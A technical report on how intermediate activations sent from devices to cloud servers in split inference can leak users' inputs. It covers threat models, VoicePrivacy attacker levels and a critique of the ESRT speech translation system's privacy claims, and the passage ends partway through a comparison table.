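# Privacy leakage from intermediate activations in edge-cloud split inference

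## What the device computes and what it sends to the cloud

Split inference runs one trained machine-learning model on two computers. The user's device, such as a phone or laptop, runs the first part and sends the resulting array of numbers to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The input, such as a recording, photo or typed question, stays on the device. However, the array can still reveal a good deal about the input, such as who spoke in a recording and in what language, and in some cases an attacker can reconstruct the input from it.

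The models in this report are neural networks, which are chains of steps called layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights (numbers fixed by training) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A tensor is an array of numbers described by its shape, so a table with 40 rows and 768 columns is a 40×768 tensor. Inference means running a trained model on new input. In split inference, the designer chooses a split point between two layers. The device runs the layers before this point and sends the resulting intermediate activations over the network to a server, which runs the remaining layers. In this report, "the tensor" means the activations sent to the server.

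The most obvious reason to split a model is memory. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026), a survey, puts the weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model at roughly 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor can hold. *Splitwise* (Younesi, Shabrang Maryan et al., 2025) puts a 13-billion-parameter model at over 50 gigabytes, while a typical mobile device has 8. Splitting moves most of that load to the server. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, with only 2.0 gigabytes of graphics memory on the local machine.

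Splitting a model also helps a company that wants to sell access to it without handing out the weights. As Fan and Wang (2026) point out in *What Does the Server See?*, the company can keep most of the weights on its own server. They also list privacy as an advantage, since the server receives activations instead of the raw input. Bandwidth is a less dependable reason to split, because the tensor sent to the server can be much smaller or much larger than the input, depending on the split point.

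Some arrangements resemble split inference but send different data over the network. Ordinary chatbots send the whole input, such as a recording or prompt, to the cloud. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back changes to its weights. Split training divides a model in the same way as split inference, but while the weights are still changing, so gradients (the correction signals of training) cross the network as well as activations. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* examines a two-node system of this kind.

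### Half a minute of speech

*Bandwidth-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Edge-Cloud Many-to-Many Speech Translation* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact sizes for the procedure in ESRT (Edge-cloud Speech Recognition and Translation), a system that translates speech among 45 languages. ESRT processes audio in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter to that length. At 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, one window of raw audio takes up 960,000 bytes.

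The device first turns the sound into a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands at 3,000 moments, one every hundredth of a second. The grid then goes through an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw input into activations. ESRT uses the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, with its weights unchanged. The encoder outputs 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), one for every fiftieth of a second, with 1,280 numbers in each.

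That is far too much data to send efficiently, so a second, smaller network, the Q-Former, condenses it. A Q-Former has a fixed set of vectors, called queries, learned in training. It compares each query with the encoder's vectors and computes a weighted blend of them, giving more weight to closer matches. Each blend can draw on any part of the half minute. This Q-Former has 40 queries, so the device always sends 40 vectors of 768 numbers each.

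| Stage on the device | Shape | Count of numbers | Bytes, at two per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio, 30 seconds | 480,000 samples | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| Spectrogram | 128×3000 | 384,000 | 768,000 |
| Encoder output | 1500×1280 | 1,920,000 | 3,840,000 |
| Q-Former tensor (sent) | 40×768 | 30,720 | 61,440 |

A split directly after the encoder would have produced four times as many bytes as the raw audio. The Q-Former reduces the output to about a sixteenth of the raw audio's size in ESRT-12B-Lite, the variant with the smallest payload, which sends 40 vectors. The two main variants send 80 vectors, or 122,880 bytes. Halving the number of vectors lowered the average score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, only from 88.1 to 87.6 for translation from English into 44 languages. These size comparisons are with uncompressed audio. A speech codec running at 16 kilobits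 a second, an ordinary rate for internet calls, would fit the same half minute into 60,000 bytes.

On the server, a small network expands each vector from 768 numbers to the language model's input width, which is 3,840 in the 12-billion-parameter version. The server then joins these vectors to those of a short text prompt and feeds the whole sequence to the language model, which writes a transcript of the speech followed by its translation. The server therefore obtains the user's words in normal operation, regardless of what the tensor reveals about the voice.

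### A typed prompt

For text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this number to find the token's row in a table that has one row for each vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token inside the model. A prompt of *n* tokens thus becomes a tensor of *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width of the model.

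This tensor, call it *h*₀, passes through a stack of transformer blocks, the repeated unit of modern language models. Each block has an attention step, which lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position by itself. The output of a block is known as a hidden state, and it has the same *n*×*d* shape as the input. If the device holds the first *k* blocks, it computes

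*h*ₖ = Bₖ(… B₂(B₁(*h*₀)) …)

and sends *h*ₖ. In the protocol that Fan and Wang describe, *k* is a small fraction of the total, so that the device does little of the work.

This pipeline has no equivalent of the Q-Former, so the tensor grows with the prompt. The smaller of the two models in Cunningham's prototype, Mistral 7B, has a width of 4,096. At two bytes per number, each token takes 8,192 bytes, whereas its index in the model's vocabulary of about 32,000 entries would fit into two. A medical question of 112 tokens, about the average in a set of patient–doctor dialogues that Fan and Wang used, would produce about 917,000 bytes, nearly as much as ESRT's half minute of raw audio. Splitting a language model for text to gain privacy or save memory therefore uses more bandwidth than sending the text itself.

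Split inference also slows down text generation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and every new token has to go through all the layers, so each one requires another trip across the network. To limit the delay, the server stores its own layers' intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so after the first step the device only has to send the newest token's hidden state. Over connections with a round trip of 80 to 85 milliseconds, Cunningham measured about 8 to 11 tokens a second with this scheme.

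### What comes back, and what goes along

In the simplest design, the server runs the model through its last layer, picks the next token and returns it to the device. ESRT works this way, as does Fan and Wang's protocol. The server then has the complete answer, which for many questions reveals a lot about the prompt.

Cunningham's design withholds the answer from the cloud by running both ends of the model locally. The local machine runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks, along with the embedding table and the final step that turns a hidden state into a token. The cloud runs the middle 28 blocks and returns a hidden state of the same size as the one it received. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the final step between the device and the cloud. The cloud server returns partial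 scores for the candidate tokens, and the device adds its own share of each score and chooses the token. To save time, however, the device also guesses several tokens ahead and sends the guesses to the cloud for checking, along with the token it has just chosen, so the server still receives the answer token by token.

All of these systems send other data with the tensor. Cunningham's messages start with a readable header that gives the tensor's shape, and hence the number of tokens, along with a flag that distinguishes prompts from generated tokens. The server keeps its cache under a session identifier. Li and colleagues attach the device type, a language identifier and instructions on how much of the stored conversation the cloud may use. They encrypt the tensor in transit, but the server must decrypt it to compute. ESRT sends the text prompt with the speech tensor, and the prompts that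 Du and colleagues used in training consist of source and target language tags. When a user wants the same recording in another language, the device sends only a file identifier, because the server has kept the earlier tensor.

Labels of this kind are explicit annotations. Reading them takes no attack on the tensor.

### Products and prototypes

As of late 2026, commercial systems mostly divide work between device and cloud by task. Chen and colleagues note that mainstream services such as ChatGPT run in data centres, while Google's Gemini Nano, at 1.8 or 3.25 billion parameters, runs entirely on the phone. Apple combines the two approaches. A model on the device decides whether it can handle a request, and if it can't, the device sends the relevant data, such as an email the user wants proofread, to a service called Private Cloud Compute. The server receives the email itself, so protection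 depends on how Apple builds and restricts the server. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in 2026 that it was extending the service to Google's data centres. Mitchell's *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (2026) reviewed the "hybrid inference" that hardware makers were promoting in June 2026, which also involved deciding which tasks stay local.

Chen and colleagues cite research work on layer-by-layer splitting between device and cloud. Cunningham's system ran over real networks with rented cloud processors, but its "device" was a machine with a desktop graphics card. Li and colleagues tested their prototype under controlled network conditions. The code page for *ESRT* (2026) offered a script for offline testing and listed a guide to online deployment as forthcoming.

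Some production software supports part of split inference. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a feature of the company's model-serving product that accepts embeddings in place of text, which NVIDIA recommends for privacy. This is the shallowest possible split, because the sender only looks up the embeddings in a table and runs no transformer blocks. In NVIDIA's architecture, a proxy may do the look-up for the client. The text then leaves the client, so the privacy benefit depends on who runs the proxy. The request names the model in plain text, and the reply contains the generated text, an identifier and a timestamp. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes the same feature in a widely used open-source server, which accepts embeddings and ordinary text in the same message. The vLLM developers warn operators to enable it only for trusted users, because a tensor of the wrong shape may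 crash the server.

Standards bodies expect wider use of split inference, at least for video. MPEG, the group behind the common video-compression formats, has issued a committee draft of Feature Coding for Machines, a format for compressing the features that split inference transmits. ISO lists the format as under development. In *ISO/IEC CD 23888-4*, the Serbian standards institute ISS gives 9 May 2026 as the start date of the committee's ballot.

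### "Raw data never leaves the device"

The intuition behind using split inference for privacy is that the recording or prompt stays with the user, and the server receives only a block of numbers that no person could read. If a network like the Q-Former compresses the input, some of the information is also permanently lost. Du and colleagues at first claimed that their design prevents the leakage of voiceprints, which are numerical summaries of a voice that can identify the speaker.

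The tensor can reveal the user's input even though a person cannot read it. The server's half of the model extracts enough from it to translate the speech or answer the question, so the tensor must contain at least that much of the content. In NVIDIA's example, the embeddings come from the same public model that the server runs. Each token has its own row in that model's embedding table, so the server can look the tokens up again. Deeper split points and lossy compression make it harder for an attacker to recover the input, but one cannot tell how much harder from the tensor's size. ESRT's tensor has 30,720 numbers, while common speaker-recognition systems fit a voiceprint into a few hundred.

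Fan and Wang call for rigorous scrutiny of the assumption that hidden states are safe to share, and they support their argument by reconstructing prompts from them. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states engineers commonly consider safe to share can expose sensitive personal attributes by themselves. Whether a tensor protects a particular secret has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on who sees the tensor and what they already know about the model that produced it.

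## Who can read the tensor and what they are assumed to know

A threat model states what an attacker can see, what they already know, how they behave and what they want to find out. A claim that a tensor "hides the speaker" means little without one, because the company that trained the encoder may easily read a tensor that a stranger cannot. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats privacy as a game between users, who share data to get something done, and attackers, who use that data to infer things about them. It points out that the protection offered by voice-disguising methods had been unclear because the field had no formal attack model and no common datasets or measures. Studies of split inference still differ widely in the attackers they assume.

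### Position, knowledge, conduct and goal

The attacker's position determines which data they get. An eavesdropper, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot, copies traffic between the device and the server. The cloud operator receives the tensor as part of the service. Someone else may obtain it later from a cache, log or backup. Tomashenko and colleagues list employees, subcontractors and hackers who break into cloud storage among the possible attackers. Later access matters for ESRT because its server keeps tensors for reuse.

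Other users can be attackers too. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. A participant receives the previous participant's activations and tries to recover the prompt from them.

The attacker's assumed knowledge mostly concerns the device's part of the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute the tensor that any input would produce. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most submit inputs and collect the resulting tensors. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes an early study that covered three cases. With the weights, the attacker adjusts a guessed input until it produces the observed tensor. With queries only, the attacker trains a second network to turn tensors back into inputs. With neither weights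 nor queries, the attacker first builds an approximate copy of the device's model.

One system can face several of these attackers at once. *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022) assumes a white-box cloud operator, because the device and cloud share one network. It also assumes a malicious edge device that can only use the service like any other customer. Attackers may also know something about the user, such as how they sound. In *Split Inference*, Singh (2024) built separate reconstruction attacks for attackers with different background knowledge.

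Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator analyses whatever arrives. This attack is passive, and users cannot detect it. An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by manipulating the gradients the server sends back in split training. Split inference sends no gradients, but the server can interfere in other ways. A server that returns tokens could alter them to change what the device computes and sends next, though Fan and Wang explicitly rule this out. The operator also usually supplies the device's software, and could ship an encoder trained to preserve more about the user than the task needs. Leakage measured with a passive server is therefore a lower bound on what a dishonest operator could obtain.

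An attacker may try to reconstruct the input, infer an attribute such as the speaker's sex or language, or link two requests to one person. Linking can be done without knowing the speaker's name, since it requires only a yes-or-no judgement about whether two tensors came from the same voice. That judgement contains much less information than a recording, so a failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the other two attacks would also fail. European data protection guidance makes similar distinctions. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites linkability, singling out and inference as the legal criteria that a measure of anonymity should reflect.

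### Why the server is the harder case

Apps normally send data to a server over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects https web pages. The device and server agree on a new key for each connection and encrypt everything they exchange. An eavesdropper who copies the traffic cannot read it without the key, but can still see the size and timing of messages.

TLS protects a raw recording as well as it protects a tensor, so split inference adds very little protection against an eavesdropper when the upload is encrypted. It adds more when the encryption is missing or misconfigured, or when an employer's network equipment decrypts traffic for inspection.

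TLS does not hide the tensor from the server, which has to decrypt it to use it. After that, anyone with sufficient access to the operator's systems can read it. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He et al., 2025) names both interceptors and curious cloud servers as potential attackers, but with TLS in place only the server routinely obtains what the attack needs. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) assumes that the user's device is trusted, that every server beyond it is curious, and that the servers may pool what they observe. Any claim that split inference protects privacy has to hold against such servers.

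### Making labelled tensors

To train a network that recognises speakers from tensors, an attacker needs tensors whose speakers are known, but captured tensors have no speaker labels. Du and colleagues rely on this when they describe intercepted ESRT tensors as "essentially unlabeled representations".

An attacker who can run the device's part of the model, *M*, doesn't need labels for the captured tensors. They take public inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … with known properties *y*₁, *y*₂, …, such as the speaker's identity or language, and run each input through *M* to get a tensor *f*ᵢ = *M*(*x*ᵢ). They then train a network *G* to predict *y*ᵢ from *f*ᵢ and apply *G* to the captured tensors. If *y*ᵢ is the input *x*ᵢ itself, the same procedure trains *G* to reconstruct inputs.

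The number of pairs is limited only by the available recordings and computing time. VoxCeleb, a public collection of speech, has about 1.28 million utterances from 7,363 speakers. Du and colleagues ran the device's part of ESRT-4B on one workstation graphics card at 32.4 recordings a second, so processing the whole collection would take about 11 hours. The procedure requires no privileged access, because Whisper is public and ESRT's developers have released their trained system.

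An attacker may need far fewer pairs than that. Ren and colleagues trained their image attack on 4,096 pairs, about 0.3% of a standard training set, without using the weights of the device's model. Two earlier attacks in their comparison used 40,000 and 1.28 million pairs, respectively. Their training and test images came from the same collection, though, so a real attacker whose public photos look unlike the user's might do worse.

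An operator could already have a network that reconstructs images from tensors. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) proposes offering this reconstruction as a service, so that people can view the images or other vision models can analyse them. Running the same network on a tensor that the user expected to remain unreadable is an attack.

The obvious way to block this procedure is to keep the device's model secret. *Ensembler* (2024) uses several networks in parallel, and the client activates only some of them, which makes it harder for the server to build a decoder for the client's private network. A private client network is unusual, however. According to *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025), developers typically train the whole model in the cloud and then install the first part on devices, so the operator has the weights from the start.

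The encoder is also hard to keep secret from outsiders. Anyone who owns a device with the encoder on it can feed in recordings and try to read the resulting tensors from memory. In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker trains on collected pairs of inputs and tensors, without using the model's internal parameters, and then reconstructs other people's data. A server that has never seen the device's part of the model can try to build a substitute by training new early layers to work with the later layers it already runs.

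Randomness that differs between users is a better obstacle. If each device transforms its tensors with its own secret, input-tensor pairs made on the attacker's phone may not help with another user's tensors, in which case the attacker needs pairs made under the victim's secret. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) assumes that the attacker has such pairs because the cloud has collected auxiliary inputs together with their protected tensors.

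Labelled pairs cannot restore information that the encoder has removed. If tensors from two speakers are statistically indistinguishable, no amount of training will separate them. If an attacker can make pairs, a defender cannot claim that the attacker has nothing to train on, but it is still unknown how much information the tensor contains. Measuring that requires an experiment with an attacker trained on such pairs.

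### What the server learns from its own output

As with ESRT's transcripts, a server that computes the output can read that output even if nobody can invert the tensor. In their threat model, Fan and Wang measure only the privacy of the user's prompt, because the server generates all the later tokens itself.

*Preech* (Ahmed, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2019) describes how cloud services can extract names and addresses from a transcript, identify its topics and attribute it to an author by style. A server that transcribes what a speaker said might therefore still be able to identify them, even if every trace of their voice were removed from the tensor.

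How much the output reveals about the input depends on the task. A transcript reveals nearly all the spoken words, a chatbot's answer reveals a varying part of the question, and a label such as "dog" reveals little about the rest of a photo. Protecting the tensor is therefore more worthwhile for image classification than for transcription, where it can mainly protect what the words leave out, such as the voice and background sounds.

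A system can avoid this disclosure by running the last layers on the device, as Cunningham's does, but only if the operator lacks a copy of those layers. Mistral 7B's weights are public, so a curious operator could load its final two blocks and output step, apply them to the activations before returning them, and see which tokens are most likely. *Permutation Equivariance* also places the first and last parts of a model on the device, to hide both the inputs and their labels during training. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tests whether attacks on this arrangement can infer the inputs and labels during training.

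Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data is a stronger exception. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference*, the prediction stays encrypted until the user's device decrypts it, and neither the edge server nor the cloud receives the key.

Preech limits what can be learned from the transcript. It cuts a recording into short segments, withholds those containing sensitive words, shuffles the rest, mixes in dummy speech and can divide the segments among several transcription providers. The user's computer then removes the dummy words from the transcripts and restores the order. Ahmed and colleagues designed this for stored recordings, such as a journalist's interviews, and exclude live transcription. Dividing the segments among providers assumes that the providers don't cooperate.

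### Attacker levels in VoicePrivacy

The VoicePrivacy challenges, a series of public evaluations that began in 2020, are a useful model for stating what an attacker knows. Participants build systems that make speech sound like another person, called a pseudo-speaker. The attacker has recordings of a known person and tries to decide whether that person produced a given piece of anonymised speech.

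To do this, a speaker-matching system gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts pairs above a threshold *θ*. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal:

EER = P_false match(*θ*) = P_false rejection(*θ*)

An EER near 0% means that the attacker almost always identifies the speaker correctly, and 50% means guessing.

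Tomashenko and colleagues defined the first three levels below for the 2020 challenge, following earlier work. The fourth comes from *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019). The last column gives an equivalent of each level for split inference, with the encoder in place of the anonymisation system.

| Level | Attack on anonymised speech | Equivalent attack on a tensor |
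|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Compares it with ordinary recordings, unaware of the anonymisation | Compares it with voiceprints made from ordinary audio |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymises the known recordings too, but uses a matcher trained on original speech | Runs the known recordings through the encoder, but uses a matcher not trained on tensors |
| Semi-informed | Also retrains the matcher on anonymised speech | Also trains the matcher on labelled tensors |
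| Informed | Also knows which pseudo-speaker the system chose | Also knows any random choice the device made |

An encoder like ESRT's processes recordings deterministically, so an attacker with a copy of the encoder has everything an informed attacker would have.

The results changed drastically with the attacker's level of knowledge. On unprotected speech in the 2020 challenge, the average EER was 3.29%. A system called K2 raised it above 50% against ignorant attackers, apparently complete protection, but only to 3.75% against lazy-informed attackers. K2's voices sounded very unlike the original speakers but remained distinguishable from one another, so an attacker who processed the known recordings in the same way could match them. The best system against lazy-informed attackers reached 37.79%. On the six systems that the organisers also tested with retrained matchers, semi-informed attackers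 had substantially lower error rates than the other two kinds.

The 2022 and 2024 challenges used only semi-informed attackers, but the quality of the attack still mattered. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, warned that a badly trained matcher would overestimate the EER and give a false sense of privacy. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, then invited teams to attack seven of the 2024 systems. Eleven teams submitted results, and the best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, bringing systems that had scored at least 40% down into the 20s. The attackers had the same kind of access as before but used better models, including speaker recognisers pretrained on other data.

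In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues supplied an attacker trained first on about 9,000 hours of converted voices and then on each system's output. *LiveAnon* (2026), which tests a system for anonymising live speech, reports lazy-informed and semi-informed results separately and cautions that equal error rates (EERs) from the 2024 and 2026 protocols are not directly comparable. Any report of an EER for a speech tensor should likewise state what the attacker had access to, what they trained on and how strong their model was.

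### Assuming that the method is known

The semi-informed attacker has the anonymisation system but not its random choices. Cryptographers have long made the same distinction. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

A method is hard to keep secret because many people handle it, and it is hard to replace once it leaks, but a key is short, belongs to few people and can be changed at once. An encoder has the same weaknesses as a method because every user's device holds the same copy, the operator has it too, and replacing it may mean retraining the cloud's half of the model. A random value that a device generates for itself and never shares is much more like a key.

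The principle also applies to defences. A developer who adds noise to the tensor or trains the encoder to suppress the speaker's identity should test that defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and trains against it. K2's result shows how misleading a test without such an attacker can be.

Some real attackers will know less than the server's operator, who knows the model and usually supplied it. A thief who finds a folder of old tensors, for example, might not know which model produced them. Results for weaker attackers help to estimate that risk, but they cannot support a claim that the operator learns nothing.

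The studies below mostly assume passive attackers who want the input itself. Linking requests to a person gets more attention in research on speech.

| Study | Attacker's position | Knowledge | Conduct | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang | Server | All weights | Passive | Reconstruct the prompt |
| Ren and colleagues | Interceptor or server | No weights; 4,096 image–tensor pairs from queries | Queries the device model, then passive | Reconstruct the image |
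| Du and colleagues | Network interceptor | Tensors without labels | Passive | Reconstruct speech; infer language, duration or cloud model |
| *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* | Server, or a malicious edge device | Server: all weights; edge device: ordinary queries | Server passive; edge device sends queries | Reconstruct the input |
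| *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* | A party to the computation | Collected input–tensor pairs | Follows the protocol | Reconstruct other parties' inputs |
| *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* | Edge and cloud servers, possibly cooperating | Encrypted data, no key | Passive | Recover the input, its features or the prediction |
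| Ahmed and colleagues | Transcription provider, or anyone with access to its stored speech | Processed speech and its transcript | Passive | Identify speakers; analyse the text |
| Tomashenko and colleagues, VoicePrivacy 2024 | Anyone who obtains the shared speech | The anonymisation system and several recordings of each target speaker | Passive | Match speech to a speaker |

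## The privacy claims of one speech translation system

In the first version of their ESRT paper, published in May 2026, Du and colleagues argued that cloud translation services put users' privacy at risk by requiring them to upload raw recordings, which expose their voiceprints. An ESRT device uploads only the Q-Former's output tensor, and they wrote in the abstract that this "fundamentally prevents voiceprint leakage". They had not tested whether an attacker could recognise speakers from the tensor. They also claimed that the tensor retains no information about a recording's length, but their only privacy experiment contradicted this. A revision available by August 2026 omits both claims.

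### The four mechanisms

In the first version, Du and colleagues attributed ESRT's privacy to four mechanisms:

- The Q-Former compresses the spectrogram's 384,000 numbers to 30,720, a factor of 12.5. This permanently discards some information, so speech should be harder to reconstruct.
- The tensor has the same shape whichever language model the cloud runs. An attacker therefore can't identify that model from the tensor, which should also make it harder to train a reconstruction network.
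- The device pads every recording to 30 seconds, so the tensor supposedly retains no information about how long the recording was or when in the window someone spoke.
- The tensor contains no explicit language identifier, so an eavesdropper shouldn't be able to infer the language. Du and colleagues add that multilingual vocoders, networks that generate audible speech from acoustic features, need a language label as input.

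Hiding the cloud model, the duration or the language does not hide who is speaking, so the claim about voiceprints depends on the compression alone. Du and colleagues object to cloud services because the server receives the user's voice, but their arguments about the model and the language apply only to an eavesdropper, because the server's operator already knows which language model it runs and can read the transcript.

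Most of these features came from the team's earlier work, where they served other purposes. *MCAT* (Du, Liu et al., 2025) described a speech translator for 70 languages with the same Whisper encoder and a similar Q-Former. The team compressed the speech so that the language model would have fewer vectors to process and run faster, and padded recordings because Whisper's encoder accepts only fixed-length inputs. These features may still protect privacy, but nobody had tuned them against an attacker, so any protection was a side effect of unknown size.

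MCAT also shows that a few dozen vectors can hold the spoken words. Its Q-Former produces 150 vectors, which a pooling step reduces to 30, a quarter fewer than ESRT-12B-Lite sends. The larger MCAT model still averaged 87.1 on COMET for translation from English into 44 languages, one point below ESRT-12B.

It is harder to tell whether the voice also survives. ESRT's training rewarded accurate transcripts and translations, with no penalty for keeping information about the speaker. The Q-Former may have dropped much of the voice because it didn't help with the task, or may have kept much of it. The factor of 12.5 applies only to ESRT-12B-Lite. The two main variants send twice as many vectors, so their factor is 6.25.

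The different tensor sizes weaken the claim about the cloud model too. ESRT-4B and ESRT-12B both send 80 vectors, so an attacker can't tell them apart by shape, but a tensor of 40 vectors identifies ESRT-12B-Lite. To recover the recording, an attacker mainly needs to know the encoder and Q-Former that produced the tensor, rather than the cloud model. If the attacker can't tell which of two Q-Formers a device uses, they can train one reconstruction network for each.

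### The language tags in the prompt

ESRT's prompts consist of explicit identifiers, although the tensor may lack them. To translate English speech into German, for example, the language model receives a tag for English followed by one for German. Du and colleagues made these tags by replacing 102 unused entries in the model's vocabulary with language identifiers.

Both tags reach the cloud. In the paper's breakdown of the processing stages, the cloud turns the text prompt into embeddings and joins them to the speech vectors before running the language model. In the caption of the architecture diagram, however, text embeddings pass between the device and the cloud. It makes little difference which form the device sends, since the operator can read a tag as either text or an embedding.

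The server needs the target tag to translate into the right language. Including the source tag in the prompt is a design choice, but removing it would not hide the source language from the server, which also has a transcript in that language. The model's training examples contain the transcript, then both tags, then the translation, so the server generates the source tag itself.

The missing language identifier makes little difference to an eavesdropper, who can read both the tensor and the tags on an unencrypted connection and neither on an encrypted one. It matters only if someone obtains the tensor without its prompt, for example by stealing stored tensors. The thief would have to infer the language from the tensor's values. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the tensor implicitly encodes the language, but they didn't test how easily a classifier could extract it. Needing a language label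 would also do little to stop someone using a vocoder, because they could try all 45 languages.

### Unlabelled tensors and public weights

Du and colleagues also argued that an interceptor would receive unlabelled data "with no discernible structure for supervised learning". Supervised learning means training a network on examples paired with the correct answers. An attacker who can run the encoder can make such pairs from public recordings, as Du and colleagues did when they trained a network to reconstruct spectrograms from tensors. ESRT's language model learned to transcribe speech from Q-Former output through supervised training, so the tensors must have enough structure to learn from.

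Du and colleagues made this easier by releasing the system. By September 2026, the first author's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed ESRT-4B, its language model and Whisper's encoder. They also published a test script that runs the device's half and then the cloud's half.

An attacker who captures a tensor from a device running the released ESRT-4B weights may therefore be able to read the transcript without training anything, by feeding the tensor into their own copy of the cloud's half of the model. If they didn't know the source language, they could try each language tag in turn. The Hugging Face page listed no 12-billion-parameter version, so tensors from the larger variants would take more work unless the attacker found those weights elsewhere. Publishing the weights was still good for privacy research because it lets outsiders test the system's privacy claims.

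### The reconstruction test

For their privacy experiment, Du and colleagues trained a network to turn a 40×768 tensor back into a 128×3000 spectrogram. They treated the spectrogram as an image and used an inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of pictures. The resulting audio was noisy and unintelligible, but the duration of the predicted speech closely matched the original.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tensor retains no information about length. Padding gives all tensors the same shape, but the encoder also processes the silence. Ten seconds of speech followed by twenty seconds of silence will generally produce different values from twenty-five seconds of speech followed by five of silence, and a network can learn that difference. In the revision, Du and colleagues describe the reconstruction as capturing "coarse temporal structure and approximate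 duration", which also weakens their earlier claim about the timing of speech within the window.

They illustrate the match with an example and give no average error over many recordings. A network that always guessed a typical length would sometimes be right by chance, so the experiment doesn't show how precisely an attacker could measure duration.

Even without the experiment, the claim that the tensor contains no information about the duration of the speech would fail, because the server has to be able to write a transcript from the tensor, and the length of a transcript suggests roughly how long the person spoke. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a 25-word transcript suggests about ten seconds of speech, and a 60-word transcript about 24 seconds.

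ESRT's language model can transcribe the words from a tensor of the same kind, so the inpainting network failed to extract information that was there when it produced unintelligible audio. It could also have missed the speaker's voice, even if the tensor preserves it. The failure suggests that turning an ESRT tensor back into clear sound takes more than a simple attempt, but we can infer little from it about what an attacker could do with more training data or a network already trained to generate speech.

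The test also used the 40-vector tensor of ESRT-12B-Lite. Du and colleagues didn't report a reconstruction from the main variants' tensors, which give an attacker twice as many numbers.

### Tests that the claims needed

Du and colleagues could have tested the voiceprint claim by training a speaker matcher on labelled ESRT tensors, as a semi-informed attacker would, and measuring its EER on people who were not in the training data. An EER near 50% with a strong matcher would have supported their claim, and an EER of a few per cent would have refuted it.

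Testing the language claim would have been easier still, because Du and colleagues had already trained and evaluated ESRT in all 45 languages on FLEURS, a collection of speech with language labels. They could have trained a classifier to predict the language from the tensor alone and compared its accuracy with guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time if all the languages were equally common. They could have tested the claim about the cloud model by passing the same recordings through the devices' halves of ESRT-4B and ESRT-12B, training a classifier to tell the tensors apart, and comparing its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

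They ran none of these tests and did not evaluate the attacker described above, who uses the released cloud half to read intercepted tensors. The design itself is therefore the first version's only evidence for its claims about the speaker, the language and the cloud model.

### The feature cache

An ESRT device stores a feature cache locally and synchronises it with the cloud. For each further translation of a recording, the device sends a file identifier that refers to a tensor in this cache. If someone translated a recording into all 44 other languages with one of the main variants, the device would upload 122,880 bytes of speech data once instead of 44 times, which would total about 5.4 million bytes. A service that accepts raw audio could cache recordings in the same way, so this saving doesn't depend on splitting the model.

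The cache weakens privacy because the server has to keep each tensor in case the user wants another language, instead of deleting it as soon as the translation is finished. Du and colleagues specify no time limit for this storage. Anyone who breaks into the server can steal the stored tensors and attack them years later with methods that didn't exist when the users uploaded them.

The identifier also links requests. If a user asks for the same file in Polish and later in Turkish, the operator knows that both requests concern one recording without comparing the tensors. The operator may also learn something about the intended audience. The operator could limit these risks by deleting tensors after a short period and using random identifiers that expire with them. Neither measure would affect what the operator can learn while the server processes the first request.

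### The revision

In the revised paper, Du and colleagues dropped the list of four mechanisms and the claim about voiceprints. They kept the reconstruction test but drew a much weaker conclusion from it.

| Subject | First version, May 2026 | Revision, available by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The design prevents voiceprint leakage | The activations may still expose information about the speaker |
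| Language | Eavesdroppers cannot infer it | The activations may still expose linguistic information |
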